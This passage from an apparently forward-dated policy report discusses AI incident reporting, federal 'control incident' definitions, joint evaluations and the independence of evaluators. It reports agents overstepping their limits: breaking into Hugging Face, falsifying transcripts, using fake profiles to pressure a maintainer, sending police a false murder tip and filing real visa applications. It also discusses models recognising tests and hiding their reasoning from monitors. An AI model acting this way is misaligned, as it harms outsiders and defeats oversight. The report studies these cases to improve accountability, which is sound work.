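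OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version contained more than a hundred. METR stated that, apart from these quotations and any other removals it disclosed, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The size of the incident also limited METR's analysis. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was far too much text for three people to read, so METR had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

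METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving METR more data when METR asked, but it could have refused, and METR could not have forced it to share the data.

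### How long Anthropic's reports took

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, revealed that in another case, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

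These details come from a 10 August letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. In the letter, the office also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside testing company, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic did not answer this question in its reply. The office then asked again, and also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. By then, Anthropic had committed to working with METR on an independent review.

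On 9 October Anthropic published a report on several more incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted applications through the State Department's live website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

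In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was performing made-up tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent an invented tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, among other things, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody had forwarded the tip to the police, who later found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

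| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Mainly 11 and 12 July | By 21 July | By 16 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role confirmed on 21 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | By 9 October | 9 October |

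Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, but Hoefer's dates show that it didn't know about the tip for most of that time. It detected the tip in late September, told the police within roughly one to two weeks, and told the public two days after that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described the delay of about two months that the police complained of as the time Anthropic took to report the incident, but that figure includes time before Anthropic detected the tip.

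A rule requiring immediate notice would have sped up reporting by only the week or two that passed after detection. Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly can report an incident months after it happens and still meet the deadline. Better monitoring might also have prevented some of the incidents. If Anthropic had noticed the first visa application in May and changed the test, its model might not have filed 19 more in August.

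Nobody outside Anthropic was likely to detect these incidents. The police never saw the tip, and a government office that receives an incomplete application has little reason to suspect an AI company. Reports from victims work well when the harm is obvious, as at Hugging Face, but the two October cases left only small traces among thousands of ordinary web forms.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also briefed the White House and notified each US government agency involved, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

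In Australia, the delay came after detection. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Companies have a reason to wait because early accounts are often wrong, as the first explanation of the Hugging Face attack appears to have been. A short first notice, followed by a fuller report, would warn the victim without forcing the company to guess at the cause.

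### The White House demands immediate disclosure

President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. US federal documents of that autumn use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI, without implying that a system is cleverer than people.

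The visa applications prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

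No new law backed the warning. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

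A government can get a lot of information by asking, especially from companies that want its contracts and goodwill. Anthropic had told the White House about its October cases before the demand. But a company that withholds an embarrassing report breaks no federal reporting rule, and officials may never learn about the incident. By November the task force had softened its approach and was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

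### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The day after the task force's meeting, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They wrote mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the practices particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

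NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set. These limits may define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it.

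A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires harm to outsiders. An agent that escapes its test environment without damaging anything has therefore caused a control incident, though most databases and laws would call this a near miss or a hazard, if they counted it at all.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information in it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing files, that is a cybersecurity incident, but the agencies would not treat the criminal's instructions as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything,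 for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the agencies' new definition well, because the model was told to work in a practice environment and moved into a real government process. The police tip is a harder case. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so the definition would apply only if an implicit limit ruled out lying to the police. Most people would say there was such a limit, but a developer in Anthropic's position could still argue that one message in a spam folder was not "significant". The agencies leave severity scoring to future work, so for now each company must decide for itself which incidents are significant.

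### What the ten practices ask of developers

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Four of them matter most to people outside the company:

- **Evidence.** Developers should collect, keep and analyse evidence. Hoefer lists tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of the root cause and a report after the event.
- **Affected parties.** Developers should coordinate with those an incident affects. They should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them.
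- **Government.** Developers should notify the government. There are channels for sharing information about both incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.
- **The public.** Developers should share information publicly.

The advice on evidence closely fits the summer's events. Tamper-resistant logs would help when agents falsify transcripts, as OpenAI's did, and routinely analysing causes would make investigators less likely to settle on the first plausible explanation. NIST, NSA and CISA also want developers to agree in advance on criteria for recognising incidents, run drills and work with independent auditors. A company that had followed all this advice would probably have told Australia sooner, because it would have known whom to contact and when.

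The guidance is also better than the state laws at covering events that hurt nobody. But companies can ignore it, and those most likely to follow it are probably the ones that already take incidents seriously.

Government and industry were discussing many of these problems before the summer. On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) summarises the report. The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so its scope included both a bank's faulty chatbot and an escaped agent.

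NIST plans to revise its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, develop resources for model developers, and work on monitoring, evidence and information sharing. It also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. The incidents that followed show why this is urgent, since organisations that haven't agreed beforehand who is monitoring a test can each assume that the other is doing it. An outside laboratory was running the test in which Gemini hacked three companies, and Casar's office had to ask who was responsible for reading the logs of Anthropic's tests.

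### Would GovAI's recommendations have helped?

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published seven recommendations on incident reporting on 18 September, three weeks before Anthropic's October report. The cases in that report therefore test the recommendations on events GovAI had not seen. The effects and costs in the table are estimates based on the cases.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed | Main cost |
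|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California could have received a report on Hugging Face | Many unimportant reports |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Regulators could have heard of earlier problems in training | More company secrets in officials' hands |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI could not have limited the scope of METR's inquiry | Expert time and access to confidential data |
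| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers | Victims could have learned sooner whose agent it was | A technical system that some agents might evade |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Fewer gaps in the evidence, and an answer about Anthropic's network logs | Storing and protecting sensitive records |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have told Australia before finishing its inquiry | Possibly weaker penalties |
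| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | An inspector might have questioned Anthropic's live web access before August | Staff who can judge whether a repair works |

The first two recommendations offer the best chance of preventing an incident. OpenAI had earlier incidents during training, and there was related activity from late June, before the attack in July. If its staff had recognised these events at the time and been required to report them, officials or other developers could have asked whether the agents in the next test were safely contained. Neither recommendation would have been enough alone. California's law excluded the Hugging Face break-in because it did not cause the kind of harm the law requires, so adding incidents from internal tests without lowering that threshold would have changed little.

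Requiring reports of near misses could also overwhelm the officials who read them. In the test that led to the break-in, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If every failed attempt to cross a limit counted, one experiment could produce more reports than a regulator could study in a year. The federal definition of a control near-miss is narrower because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of an actual incident, and companies could group similar events in one report. Officials could manage the dozens of incidents that METR, according to The Decoder, had already documented across all the major AI companies.

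Independent investigation would have done most to improve what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident. Judging by METR's experience, an investigation can require three experts on site for six days, weeks of analysis and hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. Governments could not afford to investigate every false web form this way, so it makes sense that GovAI limits the requirement to sufficiently serious cases. Compulsion might also make companies less cooperative. OpenAI gave METR additional data that METR hadn't known to request at the start, but a company under a legal order may hand over only what the order lists.

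GovAI's last recommendation looks most useful for Anthropic. On 30 July, the company disclosed three hacks from its cybersecurity tests. Its model filed 19 visa applications in August, and by 9 October Anthropic had cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Someone checking the repairs after July might have asked whether other kinds of tests also had access to the real internet. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and an inspector, too, might have looked only at the cybersecurity tests.

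None of the seven recommendations is mainly about monitoring, which was the weak point in the Philadelphia case. More reliable tracing could help a victim who notices something strange, and better records make it easier to search for old incidents. But a company that doesn't look at its records can have complete logs of an incident for months without knowing it happened. The federal practices are stronger on monitoring, because two of the ten concern monitoring agents and checking that the monitors work.

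### What victims need from a report

Parnes (2026) argued on 3 December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of its practices concerns affected parties and another includes a channel for their reports, but the agencies wrote the guidance for the organisations whose agents cause incidents. It is voluntary, so a victim cannot use it to make a developer hand over its logs or explain what an agent copied.

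The victims' legal position is also uncertain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees serious gaps in liability for harm caused by agents, particularly in the liability of model developers.

A more basic problem with a reporting channel at each developer is that the victim has to know which developer to contact. Hugging Face named no culprit in its first announcement, and Philadelphia's police did not know that an AI model had written to them. A small business with strange entries in its server logs is unlikely to send the same question to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a dozen other developers.

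On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). If these victims' reports went to the same place as developers' reports of control incidents, officials could match the two. For example, they could link a power company's report of an unexplained intrusion to a developer's report that same night of an agent out of bounds, even if neither company knew about the other. Officials could also send an unmatched report to every developer and ask them to search their logs. This would not be possible through developers' separate channels, and it would have been useful to Hugging Face on 16 July.

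## How can evaluation be shared among developers, governments and outside testers?

Developers, governments and outside testers can share test questions, testing software, access to models, results, and standards for testers. In late 2026, software was the easiest of these to share. Access to unreleased models and internal records was the hardest, because it depended largely on what each developer chose to allow.

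As in the pharmacy case, an evaluation can reveal that competing models share a flaw, but only if testers give every model the same questions under the same conditions. Testers who work separately repeat one another's work and produce results that nobody can compare.

### What gets in the way

| What people share | What it makes possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Comparing models from different developers | Published questions leak into training data |
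| Software | Repeating another tester's work | Different settings can still change the scores |
| Access to models and records | Testing before release and checking a developer's claims | Risk of theft, trade secrets and the need for consent |
| Results | Warning other developers and informing buyers | Some findings would help attackers or competitors |
| Standards for evaluators | Knowing whose results to trust | Little agreement on what makes an evaluator competent or independent |

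The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and anyone can download it. Test questions are harder to share. Suppose the evaluator in the pharmacy case publishes her several hundred questions about children's medicines. Developers train models on text from the web, so her questions and the correct answers may end up in the next model's training data, even if nobody tries to cheat. The model's score could then rise without the model becoming any safer.

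Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of leaked test questions in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote new questions to match a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, although many of the leading models did about equally well on both. Leaks can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as raise scores. Keeping the questions secret avoids the problem, but then outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

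Some results are dangerous to publish. If a tester announces that a particular model gave useful advice on a difficult step in making a virus, a terrorist learns which model to ask and what to ask it. Other results are commercially sensitive because they reveal how a company trains its models. Evaluators who want to see such material must be able to keep it secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

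Standards for evaluators are at an early stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose models. Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. In a progress report, METR (2025) names AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and STREAM, which covers how results are reported. Readers can ask whether an evaluator met these standards, but an evaluator that ignores them may still run tests.

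### What government institutes learned by testing together

The UK and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Governments can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks in their tests, which private laboratories usually can't. Both institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

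They also share work with private evaluators. METR says it partners with the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by NIST and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but several governments may therefore be relying on the same small group of people.

In November 2024, ten members formed an international network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A year later, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

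One of the network's joint exercises, led by Singapore's institute, tested whether models behave as safely in other languages as they do in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the exercise. The participants tested two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anyone can download both models, so the institutes didn't have to negotiate access with a developer.

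The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm, but the participants also found problems with their own measurements. They had used both a language model and human reviewers to judge the replies, and how much the two agreed depended on the language. Literal translations sometimes lost the cultural context, and human reviewers needed clearer instructions. For example, reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is safe if it refuses the request in its first sentence and then partly answers it.

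A low score in Telugu could therefore be caused by the model, the translator or the judge. One institute working alone in its own language would probably have missed this. The exercise is good evidence for joint testing, but it provides little information about frontier risks because the two models were not among the most capable.

The network later ran an exercise on AI agents, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those for cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to test agents and did not try to rank them. This was sensible, because an agent's score depends on many choices that don't arise with a chatbot, such as which tools it may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. An agent that fails once may succeed on its tenth try, so two honest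 testers who allow different numbers of attempts can reach opposite conclusions about whether it can break into a server.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual outer safeguards switched off. Competitors rarely do this. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings in August.

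Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. On many of the tests, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some tricks for getting around safeguards.

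The clearest disagreement was about what counts as a good answer. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. A tester who counts only false statements would prefer the Claude models, while one who also counts unhelpful refusals might not. A refusal is much safer than a guess for a parent asking about a dose of medicine, but a student revising for an exam might prefer an answer that could be wrong.

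Automatic grading was another source of disagreement. OpenAI read some of the conversations that its grading software had marked as failures and found grading mistakes. It also warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models far better and had different access to the other's. The models are now obsolete, but the exercise still shows that rival companies can test each other's models without a law requiring it or a third party overseeing it.

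But the exercise covered only models that the public could already use. A company has good reasons not to show a competitor its next model or the model's full reasoning. An outside tester can get access that a competitor probably would not. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

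### A shared benchmark with secret questions

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024 to compare developers' chatbots. It tests how chatbots respond to about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, including suicide, hate, child sexual exploitation, privacy, bad advice on specialised subjects such as health, and weapons that can kill indiscriminately. MLCommons lets developers practise on half of the prompts and keeps the other half secret for the official test. This prevents developers from training on the official test questions, though they can still train on questions in the same style.

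Language models judge the replies, and MLCommons gives each system one of five grades by comparing it with small, openly available reference models. A "Good" system produces between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable replies as the reference models. If they gave unacceptable replies to 2% of 12,000 prompts, a system that did the same would produce 240 unacceptable replies and still earn a "Good". The grade means that the system is about as safe as some existing models, which may not be safe enough for a children's hospital. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of fewer than 0.1% unacceptable replies.

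The benchmark is fairly close to common infrastructure, because many developers can use it and it covers both present harms and at least one frontier risk. But it scores only replies to single prompts. It would not have shown that an agent left to work for hours might break into Hugging Face, and it would not detect a chatbot that gives good advice at first and dangerous advice after several weeks of conversation.

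### What happened to the 2023 consortium proposal?

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed one organisation to coordinate all this testing. Its members would include both developers and outside evaluators. It would decide which tests mattered most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, protect the evaluators' independence and coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious danger.

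They listed only six outside organisations known to be evaluating large-scale risks from frontier models in September 2023, four of which had no publicly known partner. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that several might work on the same risk while nobody worked on others, that evaluators could not easily share what they learned, and that there could be a race to the bottom.

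Gruetzemacher and colleagues complained that the evaluators working with the leading companies appeared to focus entirely on extreme risks, such as deception and biological weapons. They wanted the consortium to also cover other harms that were widespread enough to affect whole societies. They left ordinary accidents with self-driving cars to others, and thought that harms outside their definition would need a separate layer of evaluation. The consortium would probably not have evaluated a biased hiring program at one company.

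They planned to collect comments, do more research, hold workshops, write a final proposal, raise money and only then create the consortium. The consortium seems never to have formed, but several organisations have taken on parts of its planned work. Governments share methods through their network, evaluators have written AEF-1, developers exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and MLCommons runs a common benchmark. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, one of the six evaluators on the 2023 list, became METR.

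This division of the work has some advantages. The institutes could run a joint test without waiting for every developer to agree on a charter, and a consortium that included developers might have struggled to criticise them. But none of these organisations assigns evaluators to developers or decides which risks have had too little testing. Developers still largely make both decisions themselves, although these were the functions that most needed a central body.

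### Two independent tests in 2026

Two tests published within two weeks of each other in autumn 2026 show what an evaluator gains and loses by asking for a company's permission. One checked what chatbots tell voters, and the other was carried out by METR inside Anthropic.

| | Voting test | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do chatbots answer correctly about voting and candidates? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? |
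| Access | Products and interfaces that customers use | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews |
| Company's permission | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Company's control over publication | None | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Largely, though the chatbots' answers change | No |

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, hired the firm Dewey Digital to run the voting test. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races in the midterm elections, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

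In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline. Both figures matter because an outdated detail on a web page is a much smaller failure than the wrong election date.

The services also differed greatly. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The researchers also asked some questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English, a gap that a test counting only false statements would have missed.

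Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

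The objection to testing through the developer interface is reasonable in principle, because these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Testers who put election questions to five models in 2024 made the same point in the Las Vegas Sun. Their experts judged half of the answers inaccurate. But if the nonprofit's comparison is sound, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. Failures through the interface matter anyway, because a company such as the pharmacy would use it to build its app. The best report would give separate results for the website and the interface.

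Testers need shared definitions as much as shared interfaces. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can be correct as far as it goes, so this finding does not mean that the chatbots had become twice as accurate by October. If two testers had agreed on one set of questions and one definition of an error, they could have shown whether the answers were improving before election day.

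### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR wanted to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which nobody could do from outside the company. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than governments and companies expect. Anthropic gave a METR team access to internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how its employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from August to October.

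METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

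The estimate depends on difficult choices. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It would be easier to choose between these explanations if several developers had run the same secret tests over the same period.

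METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one of METR's central conclusions was that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. He regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on that point too.

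METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much of the case depends on trusting METR. This is better than removing material without saying so, but it doesn't let other experts check the reasoning.

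The access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using figures from the private version, METR worked out that a leading indicator Anthropic relied on put the speed-up at 1.97 times. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

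The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording made an uncertain question look settled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders could not have found the difference in wording by testing Claude.

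METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it. An evaluator that could only mark claims as true or false would have passed the report without challenging the weak survey.

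### What if the model recognises the test?

Even an evaluator with full access can get misleading results. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently with real users, and a tester can repeat the test thousands of times and get the same result each time.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Current models are far more capable, so people may no longer be better at this. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently because of it.

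Testers often look for signs of this problem in a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that a company's files look fake and that it should be careful, the tester knows to distrust the result. This evidence is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Raw reasoning was an important part of the access the four companies gave METR in the spring pilot, so evaluators may need other kinds of access to learn as much in future.

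The more developers use the same test, the easier it becomes for models to recognise, because its format and typical scenarios appear more often in papers, discussions and training data. A common format for recording results does no harm, but the test scenarios need to vary. Testers could base them on anonymised records of real use and replace them often. They could also compare test results with incident reports, because a model that passes every test on medical advice but keeps drawing complaints from parents may be behaving differently when it is not being tested.

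### Who chooses, pays and licenses the evaluators?

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators and set the terms. These terms have varied even within Anthropic's work with METR. For a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR received benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model with visible reasoning. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it before METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026). For another review, of Anthropic's claims about models misbehaving in high-stakes settings, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report,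 so they could judge its argument better than its facts.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Its other evaluators are SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture sells services built on Claude through a business partnership with Anthropic. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it would lose something by publishing a damaging review.

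METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure, though, because METR accepts free use of the models it studies and, as it acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation, depends on developers' goodwill.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that how evaluators are chosen and paid can greatly affect how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,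 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI agent, and Gujarat had many auditors, while only a handful of organisations could do what METR did at Anthropic. Random assignment would make little difference with so few candidates, but developers could still pay evaluators through a common fund, and a second evaluator could recheck part of the first one's work.

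Governments could also license evaluators, which became a political dispute in the United States in October. Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Without licences, a developer could hire a friendly firm with little expertise and truthfully announce that it had passed an outside evaluation. It is also uncomfortable for a developer to draft the rules on who may evaluate it.

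There are reasonable arguments against licences too. The science of evaluation is changing quickly, so a licensing exam written in 2026 could soon reward outdated methods. Established evaluators might help write requirements that newcomers can't afford to meet. A government could also withhold licences from evaluators whose findings embarrassed it or a company it favoured.

The two autumn tests suggest that a licence would be useful for evaluators who cannot publish their evidence. The nonprofit that checked chatbots' answers about voting used no confidential information, and anyone who doubted its results could ask the same questions. Requiring a licence for that kind of work would mainly protect companies from criticism. METR, however, asked the public to accept conclusions based on evidence it could not publish. A licence for evaluators in that position could require them to prove their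 competence, handle data securely and disclose financial ties. It could also give them a right to the records they need, so that a developer could no longer punish a critical review by refusing access the next time.

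## Can developers' safety disclosures be compared and checked?

The subjects that AI developers disclose are fairly easy to compare, but their published test results are much harder to compare because each developer chooses its own tests and its own way of counting. Outsiders usually lack the access needed to check those results, and few governments are ready to check them on outsiders' behalf. Verification was one of the weaker areas in the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed.

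### What developers publish, and who can use it

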